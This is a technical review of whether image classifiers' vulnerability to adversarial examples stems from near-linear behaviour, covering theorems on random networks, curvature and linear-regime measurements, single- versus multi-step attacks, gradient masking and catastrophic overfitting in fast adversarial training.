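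With inputs scaled to length 1 and starting weights of variance 1, the output has constant size and the gradient norm is of order √d. Moving one neuron's weights by C/√m changes the output by at most C/m, so all m neurons together can change it by up to C, which can be enough to correct the labels. The same movement changes the gradient by an amount that is small compared with √d, even after counting the neurons that switch on or off. Lazy training can therefore change the network's answers, but it can't reduce the gradient much.

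The theorem covers every network whose weights are within the allowed distance of their starting values, whatever algorithm trained it. With high probability over the starting weights, one gradient step of length about 1/√d flips the sign of the output on a given input in all of these networks. For any distribution of inputs of length 1, the error under attack is at least 90%. Adversarial training doesn't help if the weights stay within that distance.

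Lazy training is often described as linear because it makes the network's output nearly linear in the weights. The attack relies on a different property, that the output is nearly linear in the input. These networks have both properties because they are wide and their weights stay close to their random initial values.

Wang and colleagues tested this on MNIST 0s and 1s, resized to between 25 and 784 pixels. Networks trained within the lazy limit had less than 1% test error, and the perturbation needed to fool them shrank like 1/√d as the number of pixels, d, increased. The theorem requires at least d^2.4 neurons, or about 9 million for full-size digits, but the largest network had 100,000. As in the simulations with random weights, the pattern appeared well outside the conditions of the proof.

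A further experiment used adversarial training on full-size digits with an attack budget of 0.2, a fifth of the image's length. When each neuron's weights could move by no more than about 25/√m, accuracy under attack quickly fell to zero. When they could move slightly further, training produced networks that withstood every PGD attack. For m = 1,000 neurons, this threshold is about 0.8, or about 3% of a starting weight vector's length of 28. On this easy task, a change of about that size was enough to remove the vulnerability of random networks.

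### Networks trained without that limit

*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* proves that some trained networks are nearly linear in directions perpendicular to the data. It uses the setting of Melamed and colleagues, in which the data lie on a flat sheet and the weights perpendicular to that sheet keep their starting values. For smooth activations whose slope stays above a positive constant, the perpendicular part of the gradient hardly changes during a perpendicular step much shorter than √d. This holds however far training moves the other weights. The theorem does not cover steps along the sheet, where training has changed the weights.

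Montanari and Wu also cite a 2022 theorem by Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir on two-layer ReLU networks trained to fit their data perfectly. These networks are non-robust if they are trained on at most about √d examples, which is 28 for full-size MNIST digits.

The theorems show that random networks are vulnerable by default. Daniely and Schacham conclude that one should expect adversarial examples unless something restricts the weights or the inputs. Accuracy alone doesn't guarantee that training has removed this vulnerability, since lazy networks can be accurate and still vulnerable.

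But the constant-step argument depends on the output being small, and training can make the output much larger relative to the gradient by aligning the weights with the images. Tanay and Griffin's robust toy classifier, for example, is exactly linear, but the distance from its images to the boundary grows like √d as the images get larger, so a step of constant length doesn't reach the boundary.

The theorems show that near-linearity is enough for a single-step attack to succeed on a typical random network, where the output is small, but not that it explains why trained networks are vulnerable. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear, and in some networks training shortens the distance over which the linear approximation holds.

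## How far trained networks follow their linear approximation

The theorems on random weights do not show whether trained networks respond almost linearly to perturbations as large as those in real attacks. Two sets of measurements seem to disagree on this. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average size of a network's gradients is almost enough to predict how vulnerable it is. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that the linear approximation of a trained network usually fails before the perturbation reaches a single gray level.

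### Gradient size and vulnerability

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks of one architecture on CIFAR-10 with several training methods, each at many strengths. Some methods penalized large gradients, and others used one-step or PGD adversarial examples. They then attacked every network with PGD at a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, about 1.3 gray levels. When they plotted the share of images whose label changed against the network's average gradient size, the networks lay almost on a single curve, whatever the training method.

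The type of attack made little difference to this relation. In ten of the networks, vulnerability rose almost in proportion to gradient size under FGSM, single-step and multi-step Euclidean attacks, and DeepFool, which repeatedly steps to the nearest boundary of the linear approximation. Some attacks fooled more images than others, but the curves had the same shape.

The group concluded that large gradients are the primary cause of adversarial examples, which is a claim about how steep each network's response is. Comparing networks can't show how straight those responses are, because an error common to all of them would leave the relation intact. If every network's loss rose by twice the amount its gradient predicted, the networks would still lie on one curve.

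In a related experiment, the loss rose by about twice the amount predicted by the linear approximation. Using CIFAR-10 photographs enlarged to 256 pixels per side, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues divided the average rise in the loss under attack by the attack budget, which was only a fifth of a gray level. This gives the average slope between the original image and the adversarial one. Throughout training, the slope closely followed the gradient at the original image but was about twice as large.

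Such a doubling doesn't establish whether the class scores change linearly, because cross-entropy can produce it even if they do. With two classes, the slope of the loss equals the slope of the score gap times the probability of the wrong class. An attack raises that probability, so the loss gets steeper as the attack proceeds. If the score gap falls steadily from 2 to 0, the loss rises 2.4 times as much as its initial slope predicts. PGD may also find steeper directions than the original gradient, because it recomputes the gradient at every step.

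The probability factor also helps explain why the loss gradient predicts vulnerability so well. The loss gradient can be large because the scores change steeply with the input or because the gap between them is small, and either brings the decision boundary closer to the image.

### Curvature around images

Other researchers studied straightness by examining the shape of the decision boundary. The boundary's curvature in a given direction is the second derivative of the score gap in that direction, divided by the norm of the score gap's gradient, and a boundary with zero curvature is flat.

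In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) measured the curvature of the decision boundary of two convolutional networks at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few, and the curved directions were largely the same from image to image. They collected 200 of these directions from a batch of 100 training images and found that noise confined to them changed the predicted label much more often than noise perpendicular to them.

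Adversarial perturbations also lay more in the curved directions than random ones did. When the group projected perturbations onto the 200 directions, adversarial ones kept 60% to 64% of their length and random ones kept 25%, as expected for 200 out of 3,072 dimensions. So the boundary is flat mainly in directions where the network hardly responds, and its flatness there is little evidence of its shape in the directions an attacker uses.

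*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) similarly concluded that networks use the curved directions as features for recognizing classes. It found that flat directions leave the scores unchanged over a wide range of perturbation sizes. Along some of the curved directions, the score of a particular class overtook all the others whether the researchers added the perturbation or subtracted it. A linear score can't behave this way, because it must fall on one side if it rises on the other.

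*Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) showed that a flat boundary was also too simple a model for perturbations that fool a network on many images at once. The evidence remained mixed. *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds* (2023) cites one study that observed flat boundaries and another that reported highly curved regions between classes. Some of this disagreement may come from the choice of direction in which to examine the boundary.

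In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training greatly lowers the curvature of the loss and makes the network behave much more linearly near the data. They also found that penalizing curvature during training improves robustness.

Paiton and colleagues found flatter boundaries after adversarial training, which fits this pattern. Using a curvature formula that they say corrects errors in earlier work, they found the strongest curvature in the subspaces where the boundary lies closest to the image. Curvature was therefore correlated with vulnerability, but the evidence comes mainly from comparing two ways of training and doesn't show that curvature causes vulnerability.

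To find the distance at which a linear prediction fails, one has to perturb the image by a finite amount and compare the resulting scores with the prediction. Curvature doesn't directly give this distance, because a second derivative describes only the immediate neighborhood of a point. Inside one piece of a ReLU network, for example, the second derivative of the scores is zero, however sharply the slope changes at the edge of the piece.

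### Size ratio, cosine and departure scale

Szymkowiak and colleagues made this comparison in November 2026 for image encoders, which turn an image into a list of several hundred or more numbers called an embedding. A classifier's last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the embedding's entries. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of each embedding entry with respect to each pixel value. Multiplying it by a perturbation gives the linear prediction of how the embedding will change.

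Both the actual movement and the predicted one have a length and a direction, so the study compares them in two ways:

- The size ratio is the average squared length of the actual movement divided by the average squared length of the predicted movement. It is 1 for a linear encoder.
- The cosine is the average cosine of the angle between the actual and predicted movements. It is also 1 for a linear encoder, and it falls as the embedding turns away from the predicted direction.

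The departure scale is the smallest perturbation at which either the size ratio or the cosine leaves a chosen tolerance. At a tolerance of 10%, the size ratio must stay between 0.9 and 1.11 and the cosine must be at least 0.9. Because the size ratio uses squared lengths, the distance the embedding moves can be off by only about 5%. The limit on direction is looser, since a cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees.

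The group tested 17 perturbation sizes, from 0.0066 to 66 gray levels, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Sizes are root-mean-square changes per pixel value, so an FGSM step with ε = 1/255 has a size of exactly one gray level. For each photograph, they averaged over 2,048 random directions. They also tested the direction in which the linear approximation, given by the Jacobian, predicts the largest movement.

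To check the procedure, they applied it to three artificial encoders with known behavior. It detected no departure from linearity in the linear encoder, and its estimates for the other two were within 2% of the calculated departure scale on every image.

### Results for seven encoders

The table gives the median departure scale in gray levels. Three of the encoders learned from labeled photographs, two from images alone, and two from images paired with text.

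| Encoder | Learned from | Random directions, 10% tolerance | Random directions, 50% tolerance | Most sensitive direction, 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.0066 or less |
| ConvNeXt-T | Labels | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.027 |
| ViT-S/16 | Labels | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.0066 or less |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 0.31 | 1.23 | 0.035 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-T | Images alone | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.013 |
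| CLIP | Images and text | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.0066 or less |
| SigLIP 2 | Images and text | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.0066 or less |

Storing an image in 8 bits introduces a rounding error of about 0.29 gray levels. In every encoder except DINOv2, the linear approximation typically fails at a smaller scale than this. Even with a tolerance of 50%, which allows the squared length to double or halve and the direction to turn by 60 degrees, only DINOv2 stays within the limits up to one gray level.

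Along random directions, the embedding at first moves further than predicted. The median size ratio peaks at perturbations of 0.66 to 3.7 gray levels, depending on the encoder, and reaches only 1.3 in ResNet-50 but 8.0 in CLIP. For larger perturbations it drops, falling below 1 somewhere between 4 and 20 gray levels. In the four encoders examined more closely, the embedding kept moving faster than it had at the start, but it kept changing direction, so its movements partly canceled out.

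In the most sensitive direction, by contrast, the linear approximation predicts that the embedding will move 130 to 220 times as far as in a random direction, but the actual movement falls short from the start. At 1.17 gray levels, the median size ratio is between 0.0006 for CLIP and 0.032 for DINOv2. In terms of distance, the embedding moves only about 2% to 18% as far as predicted. A very steep slope at the image can therefore level off long before the perturbation reaches one gray level.

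ResNet-50 turns 150,528 pixel values into an embedding of 2,048 numbers, so its Jacobian predicts no change in the embedding along at least 98.6% of the input dimensions. In most images, though, once perturbations in these directions reached about one gray level, they moved the embedding as far as the linear approximation predicts for a typical random direction.

### How training changes the linear regime

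Training can greatly shorten the linear regime. In ConvNeXt-T, the median departure scale along random directions fell from 13.2 gray levels with random starting weights to 0.12 after training. In ViT-S/16 it fell from 6.9 to 0.16, and in ResNet-50 only from 0.26 to 0.15. When Szymkowiak and colleagues followed another ConvNeXt-T through training, the departure scale stayed above 13 gray levels for the first third of an epoch, dropped to 1.4 by the end of the first epoch, and reached 0.17 after 128 epochs.

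Training shortened the median departure scale along the most sensitive direction by a factor of about 20 or more in all three networks. Before training, it was 0.14 gray levels for ResNet-50, 0.59 for ConvNeXt-T and 1.25 for ViT-S/16.

These figures limit what the theorems on random weights can explain. Most of the proofs for a single gradient step rely on the gradient staying nearly constant during the step. For a color photograph, the step of length 2 discussed earlier is about 0.5% of the image's length, or roughly 0.7 gray levels if pixel values are near the middle of their range. The untrained ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S/16 are nearly linear along random directions for steps of that size, but the trained versions aren't. An attack on a trained encoder may still succeed in one step, but the whole embedding isn't close enough to linear to explain why.

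How much training on photographs shortens a network's linear regime also depends on what the network learns. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 networks that memorized randomly shuffled labels had departure scales 2.5 to 3.2 times as long as those of networks trained on the true labels.

Adversarial training with Euclidean budgets made ResNet-50's response much less steep but no straighter. As the budget rose from 0.03 to 5, the predicted movement of the embedding shrank to about a fortieth of its original length. The median departure scale stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 gray levels, compared with 0.23 for the same network without adversarial training.

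Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that adversarial training greatly reduces curvature, but this doesn't necessarily extend the distance over which a linear prediction holds. That distance depends on the curvature relative to the slope. For example, the response 2x + 20x² has a tenth of the curvature of 20x + 200x², but also a tenth of the slope, so both depart from their linear part by 10% at x = 0.01. If adversarial training reduces slope and curvature by the same factor, the linear prediction will hold over the same distance as before.

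This can't account for every result, because Paiton and colleagues found that boundary curvature fell even though it is already divided by the gradient. But boundary curvature concerns the score gap between two classes at the boundary itself, not the whole embedding near the original image, as the departure scale does.

Training against max-norm attacks with a budget of four gray levels lengthened the linear regime. The median departure scale of ResNet-50 rose from 0.23 to 0.38. ViT-S/16 also started at 0.23 but reached 0.77, while ConvNeXt-T went from 0.13 to 0.42. All three values remained far below the budget. With a budget of eight gray levels, ResNet-50's departure scale fell to 0.09, so stronger adversarial training doesn't steadily extend the linear regime.

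### What happens to a single score

An attacker doesn't need to predict how the whole embedding will move. Changing the label only requires closing the gap between two class scores, and each score is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries. Suppose the linear approximation predicts that an embedding of two numbers will move by (1, 0), and it actually moves by (0.9, 0.7). The cosine between the two movements is 0.79 and the size ratio is 1.14, so the encoder has left its linear regime by either measure. But a score that depends only on the first number still changes by 90% of the predicted amount.

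Szymkowiak and colleagues tested the linear approximation of individual scores by tracking DeepFool's steps on four ImageNet classifiers. DeepFool calculates where the nearest boundary would be if the classifier were linear, then moves the image 2% farther than that. The first step would always change the label on a linear classifier. On these four, it changed the label for only 8.5% to 39.4% of the images, depending on the classifier, but the gap between the scores of the original class and the class across the boundary typically changed by 66% to 94% of the predicted amount.

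The low success rate makes the prediction look less accurate than it is. Because DeepFool steps only 2% past the predicted boundary, the step is too short whenever the score gap changes by less than about 98% of the predicted amount. A gap that closes 94% of the way has changed quite close to linearly, but the step still counts as a failure and DeepFool has to take another.

These first steps were also tiny, with a median size of 0.06 to 0.13 gray levels, but in 77% to 90% of the images they were longer than the departure scale in their own direction. DeepFool typically finished in one step when that step lay within the linear regime, and in three or four steps when the first was more than ten times as long as the departure scale.

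The linear approximation can be less accurate for FGSM than for DeepFool because FGSM always uses its full budget. A budget of one gray level is roughly 8 to 17 times as large as DeepFool's typical first step.

ODIN, a method for detecting images unlike the training data, is the study's closest match to an FGSM step. It changes every pixel value by 0.357 gray levels, following the sign of the gradient of the logarithm of the largest class probability. It first divides the class scores by 1,000, which makes the logarithm almost a linear function of the scores, so any departure from the linear prediction comes from the encoder.

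The gradient correctly predicted whether the quantity would rise or fall in at least 97.8% of the images, but the median change was only 31% to 64% of the predicted size. Shifting pixel values by a third of a gray level was enough to produce an error this large.

### Which version of the 2014 claim suffers

The weakest version of the 2014 claim is that the gradient at an image points in a direction that fools the network. None of these measurements contradicts it, and both ODIN's results and the close relation between gradient size and vulnerability support it.

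A stronger version of the claim is that the scores change linearly over the whole perturbation, so the gradient also predicts the size of the change. DeepFool and ODIN are evidence against this version, even for single scores. The error in the gradient's prediction is moderate at a tenth of a gray level and large at a third. The long straight lines in the 2014 plot of scores against ε are consistent with these errors, because a score can bend within the first gray level and then follow a different straight line.

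The distances at which trained networks depart from their linear approximation count most against the general claim that these networks behave almost linearly around an image. They also make FGSM's success weaker evidence for that claim, since, as Szymkowiak and colleagues point out, a method can work outside the linear regime.

The evidence that steepness causes vulnerability is stronger than the evidence that straightness does. Adversarial training with Euclidean budgets reduced the slope about fortyfold but left the length of the linear regime unchanged. With most max-norm budgets, more robust networks were also straighter. The results of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues are consistent with this, since they concern the size of the gradient and don't require it to stay constant.

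### Accuracy under FGSM as a measure of linearity

Researchers sometimes use FGSM's success to measure how linear a network is, because many people associate FGSM with linearity. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) did this in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, a study of "unlearnable examples", which are training images with faint patterns added to stop a network from learning anything useful from them. They created the patterns with a linear classifier and limited the change to eight gray levels per pixel. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images with these patterns classified 12.8% of clean test images correctly, compared with 92.1% after ordinary training.

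Liu and colleagues proposed that the patterns work by making the network more linear. To test this, they measured how much accuracy each network lost under FGSM and treated a larger loss as a sign of greater linearity. When 90% of the training images contained a pattern, an attack of one gray level reduced accuracy from 74.8% to 19.6%. The same attack reduced the accuracy of a network trained only on the clean images from 68.8% to 48.6%. Seven other methods for making unlearnable examples also increased the loss of accuracy when applied to half the training images.

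The results show that these networks became more vulnerable to FGSM, but not that they became more linear. The two scores compared earlier, 1 + 20(x − 0.5) and 1 + 2(x − 0.5), are both linear, but an attack flips the sign of only the steeper one, so a test based on lost accuracy would wrongly rate the other as nonlinear.

The group reasoned that a more linear model is easier to attack because its loss landscape is "flatter and more predictable." A predictable slope does help a one-step attack, but a flatter slope weakens the attack.

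The researchers' own measurements suggest that training on the patterns made the networks steeper. It generally increased the singular values of the Jacobian, so the outputs became more sensitive to the input in more directions. A network that learns to recognize faint patterns would be expected to change in this way. When the researchers added a random pattern to a test image, the network gave the pattern's label 96.4% of the time. For a change of at most eight gray levels to override the rest of the image, the network's scores have to respond strongly to small changes, whether or not they respond linearly.

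The accuracy a network loses in an attack also depends on its accuracy beforehand. A one-gray-level attack lowered accuracy by 30.4 percentage points for the network trained with 10% of its images altered, and by 29.0 points for the network trained only on clean images. Both ended at about 62%, so the first lost more only because its accuracy was higher before the attack.

Accuracy loss under FGSM can be a misleading measure of linearity. Adversarially trained networks lose less accuracy than ordinary networks do, which would suggest that they are less linear. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the loss of these networks is less curved, and Paiton and colleagues found that their decision boundaries are flatter.

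*Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) describes a direct test of linearity, which records the correct class's score before the softmax as the FGSM budget increases and compares this curve with a straight line. The measure is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two, so a perfectly linear score gives zero however steep it is. To compare networks whose scores do bend, one should also divide the result by the total change in the score. Otherwise, a steeper network will appear more curved because its scores change more.

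## Single-step attacks, multi-step attacks and robust training

Critics of the linear explanation cite the advantage of multi-step attacks over FGSM as evidence against it. They also object that networks adversarially trained against FGSM often have no defense against PGD. If the loss were exactly linear, a network trained to withstand FGSM would withstand every other attack of the same size.

### One step against many

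Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet network from Google. FGSM caused errors on 63% to 69% of the images, while taking many small steps toward the class that the network considered least likely caused errors on more than 99%.

This gap does not by itself prove that the class scores are curved, because a second step can improve on the first even in softmax regression, whose scores are exactly linear. The loss gradient is a mixture of the score gradients weighted by the class probabilities, which shift as the image moves, so its direction can change unless there are only two classes.

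The experiments of Mądry and colleagues are harder to reconcile with a linear loss. They started PGD from many random points in the allowed region around each image. In a two-class linear model, every run would end at the same corner of that region. Their runs ended at points about as far apart as random ones, in nearly perpendicular directions from the image, but with very similar losses. Some of the perturbations pointed away from the gradient at the original image.

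### The 2014 training result and label leaking

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on a loss that combined clean MNIST digits with FGSM versions of them, recomputed from the current weights at every step. With ε = 0.25, the error rate fell from 89.4% to 17.9% on FGSM images and also fell slightly on clean digits. Training against an attack based on a linear approximation thus seemed to remove most of the weakness that the attack had exposed.

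In their experiments, FGSM images computed from the original network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than images computed from the trained network's own gradients. An attacker who knows a network's gradients should do at least as well as one who uses another network's, so this small difference suggested that the trained network's gradients had become less informative.

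When Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on ImageNet with FGSM, it classified 76.6% of clean images correctly but 88.7% of FGSM images with a budget of eight gray levels. The attack made images easier to classify, an effect the group called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the pattern it adds depends on that label, and a network can learn to identify the label from the pattern. The effect vanished when the attack didn't use the correct label or took several steps. The 2014 MNIST network also leaked labels, but on at most 79 of 10,000 test images, too few to notice among its errors.

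*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reported label leaking even when the attack did not use correct labels. It suggested that the loss curves so much that moving in the gradient's direction can lower it. This could not happen with linear scores, because their cross-entropy is convex and an FGSM step therefore raises the loss by at least the amount the gradient predicts. A network must respond nonlinearly to have a lower loss on attacked images than on clean ones, whatever information it uses from the perturbation pattern.

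To avoid label leaking, Kurakin and colleagues trained their main network on images altered by a single step toward the least likely class. When the attack could change each pixel by up to eight gray levels, this training raised accuracy under the attack from 27.2% to 74.5%. When the attack took many small steps toward the same class, accuracy was 3.0%, hardly better than an ordinary network's 1.8%.

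### Gradient masking

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained why single-step training had failed. A network can achieve a low loss on single-step adversarial images in two ways, and single-step training favors neither. The network can become robust, so that no image within the budget has a high loss, or its loss can curve so that a step along the gradient doesn't reach a high-loss image.

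They found signs of the second outcome in the network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. The average cosine similarity between single-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.13 for an ordinary Inception v3 and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one, so training had made the loss less linear around the images. It had also made the loss steeper at the images, where the average gradient norm was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary network.

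The table gives error rates with a budget of 16 gray levels. Both networks misclassified 22% of clean images.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Network trained on single-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One gradient step computed on another network, Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| A random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

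An attack computed on a different network worked better against the trained network than one computed from its own gradient. Replacing the first of two gradient steps with a random one also made the attack stronger, so the gradient at the original image was less useful for that step than a random direction. The random step moved the image out of the small region where the curvature of the loss made the gradient misleading.

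The ordinary network was not very linear at this budget either. One gradient step reached on average only 19% of the loss from a strong multi-step attack, and single-step training lowered this to 7%. On MNIST, it lowered the ratio from 17% to 0% for one convolutional network, and from 49% to 16% for a fully connected network that Tramèr and colleagues described as very close to linear. Gradient masking requires curvature, so a nearly linear network is less prone to it.

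Mądry and colleagues found the same failure on CIFAR-10 with a budget of eight gray levels. A wide residual network trained with FGSM classified 95.1% of FGSM images correctly and none of the PGD images. The same architecture trained with PGD classified 56.1% of FGSM images and 45.8% of PGD images correctly. They noted that FGSM training can work for smaller budgets, because the loss is then often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same images as PGD.

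### Catastrophic overfitting

PGD training needs several extra gradient computations for every image, which gave researchers a reason to return to single-step training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that when single-step training fails, the network first becomes moderately robust, and then its accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero. They called this catastrophic overfitting.

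Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a ResNet-18 through the collapse on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of eight gray levels. Until about epoch 23, the average loss under PGD was at most 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so FGSM's single step raised the loss nearly as much as PGD's multiple steps. Then accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

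The collapse happens because FGSM training lowers the loss at only one point per image, a fixed distance away in the direction of the gradient's sign. While the loss is nearly linear, lowering it there also lowers it at the points in between. But nothing in the training objective requires the loss to stay that way. It can develop a hump between the image and the FGSM point, so that the network classifies both correctly but misclassifies points between them.

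For example, suppose that t is the distance moved in gray levels and that the correct class leads its nearest rival by

s(t) = 1 − t(8 − t)/8

At t = 0 the lead is 1 and its slope is −1, so the linear approximation predicts a lead of −7 at t = 8. The actual lead at t = 8 is 1, so the full FGSM step fails. A multi-step attack passes through the region around t = 4, where the lead is −1 and the network misclassifies the input.

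Once the hump forms, FGSM produces harmless images, so the network is effectively training on easy examples. The FGSM loss doesn't measure the errors between the original image and the FGSM image. Multi-step training is less prone to this problem because its attack recomputes the gradient along the way and can find the hump.

### Random starts and gradient alignment

Wong and colleagues avoided the collapse by starting each FGSM step from a random point within the budget. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy against PGD attacks from 0.00% to 44.01% with a step of eight gray levels and to 46.06% with a step of ten. With a step of 16, accuracy fell back to 0.00%. Seven-step PGD training reached 50.69% but took more than five times as long.

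They thought the random start helped by exposing the network to more varied perturbations. Plain FGSM changes every pixel by exactly ε, whereas a random start also produces smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD perturbations to change every pixel by exactly ε during training. Accuracy under attack was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so the smaller changes weren't necessary.

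They proposed instead that the random start works by shortening the perturbation. The random offset and the gradient step partly cancel, and clipping to the budget shortens the perturbation further. With a random start and a ten-gray-level step, the perturbation has about the same Euclidean norm as a plain FGSM step of seven gray levels, and the linear approximation is more accurate over this shorter distance. Training with plain FGSM at seven gray levels gave 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.6% for the random start. The researchers stopped training early in both cases.

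Shortening the perturbation only postpones the collapse. In their experiments, a random start let FGSM training work at budgets of up to nine gray levels instead of six, but at ten the accuracy was zero again. Longer training can also bring the collapse back. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that the random start delayed it from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70.

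Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, acts on the curvature directly. They measured local linearity by the gradient alignment,

average of cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η))

where η is random noise within the budget. It equals 1 if the gradient has the same direction throughout the allowed region, and is near 0 if gradients at different points are almost perpendicular. It dropped sharply at the collapse. GradAlign adds a penalty to the FGSM training loss that grows as the alignment falls below 1. Of the fast methods they compared, only this one avoided the collapse at large budgets, and its robustness came close to that of ten-step PGD training.

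Gradient alignment can't make a network robust by itself. It is measured by a cosine, which doesn't depend on the length of the gradients, so making the loss ten times steeper everywhere leaves it unchanged. Even a steep linear model has an alignment of 1, the maximum. Alignment keeps the FGSM attack accurate, and training on that attack then reduces the loss at points that would otherwise fool the network.

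### Why training does not recover

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the FGSM step used to attack a network that had collapsed during training with steps of eight gray levels. Accuracy dropped sharply for a step of two gray levels but stayed high for a step of six, a pattern they called epsilon overfitting. Kurakin and colleagues had seen something similar in 2016, when networks trained with a fixed ε became robust only to that value, and had therefore chosen ε at random for each image.

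Teymourian and colleagues also proposed a warning signal, the cosine between the gradient at the start of the step and the gradient at its end. For a short step of length α in direction v, they showed that

1 − cosine ≈ (α²/2) × ‖h⊥‖², with h = Hv/‖g‖

Here g is the gradient, H is the matrix of second derivatives, and h⊥ is the part of h perpendicular to g. Because the formula divides the curvature by the size of the gradient, the signal measures how straight the loss is, regardless of its steepness. In one run, the signal began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. Their training method, SORA, varies the step length at random and shortens the steps when the gradient changes too much along them. This prevented the collapse in their experiments.

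Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, asked why training doesn't undo the damage. Pan saved a ResNet-18's weights every 100 batches during FGSM training. Over the 100 batches containing the collapse, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00. It had already been declining for 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped, as the loss became less linear, which agrees with the warning signal in SORA.

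A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Pan moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones and recomputed the attack along the way. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared. Because the collapse affects the loss so little, minimizing the loss does little to reverse it.

This explains why the collapse persists better than why it begins. Pan describes it as weights drifting at random where the loss barely constrains them. Yet Pan also found that in plain FGSM training the drift has a consistent direction, which eventually shifts the running average too, and that three separate runs all collapsed between epochs 19 and 21, so something must be pushing the weights that way. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, accuracy under FGSM doubled at the collapse, which should have lowered the training loss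 considerably. The change may therefore reduce the loss more than Pan's measurements suggest.

An earlier experiment supports the view that training cannot recover on its own. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) trained a network with plain FGSM and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network recovered each time and ended up robust.

Other recent papers describe the collapsed network differently. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that it has almost entirely lost the features shared between classes. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the FGSM pattern to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that makes a network give a particular output. Both descriptions are compatible with a curved loss. The geometric account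 is a stronger explanation because the curvature appears before robustness drops, and preventing the curvature prevents the collapse.

### Penalizing curvature and linearization error

If curvature lets a network evade training attacks, one could train the network to have a straighter loss instead of relying on the attacks alone. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did this in 2018 by adding a penalty proportional to

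‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

where z is a vector of length 1 in the direction of the gradient's sign and h is a small distance. The difference between the two gradients, divided by h, estimates the curvature in that direction. A wide residual network trained this way classified 83.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 41.4% under PGD with a budget of eight gray levels. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% and 45.8%. The penalty thus achieved most of the robustness of PGD training without training the network to classify adversarial images.

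Qin and colleagues penalized the error of the linear approximation over the whole budget. Their training loss is

L(x) + λγ + μ|g·δ\*|

where γ is again the largest error of the first-order prediction, δ\* is the perturbation at which that error occurs, and λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties. On ImageNet, their network kept 47% accuracy under a strong attack of four gray levels, which they reported as the best result at the time. Andriushchenko and Flammarion were less impressed by such penalties and wrote that they don't give more robustness than standard adversarial training.

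Both methods made networks more robust by making the loss more linear. If networks were vulnerable because they were too linear, one would expect this to make them less robust.

However, neither experiment isolates the effect of straightness, because both penalties also favor a shallow loss. If the loss around an image varies a tenth as much but keeps the same shape, the curvature penalty falls by a factor of 100 and γ by a factor of 10. Qin and colleagues' last term penalizes steepness directly. Some of the link between robustness and low curvature is also unavoidable, since a loss that hardly changes anywhere within the budget cannot curve much there. The link is weaker in measures that don't depend on steepness. For instance, Szymkowiak and colleagues found that adversarial training with Euclidean budgets did not lengthen an encoder's linear regime.

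The best recent fast training also controls how steeply a network's scores change. Pan's method penalizes the squared difference between the scores on clean and attacked images, which estimates this steepness in the direction of the attack. It also resets the weights to their running average when robustness drops. The resulting networks reached 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. None of the four runs with resets collapsed, while half of the runs without them did.

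### Does steepness save the 2014 claim?

Defenders of the linear explanation can reply that the harm comes from a steep response, and that a loss with a gentle, constant slope is both linear and robust. The 2014 paper makes part of this reply when it notes that deep networks, unlike shallow linear models, can be constant near each training image and still give different answers for different images.

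If two images are a distance of 1 apart and have scores of −1 and 1, a linear score must have a slope of 2 along the line between them, including next to each image. A nonlinear score can be flat near both images and rise only in the middle. A robust network can therefore be almost linear close to the data, but it must be nonlinear farther away.

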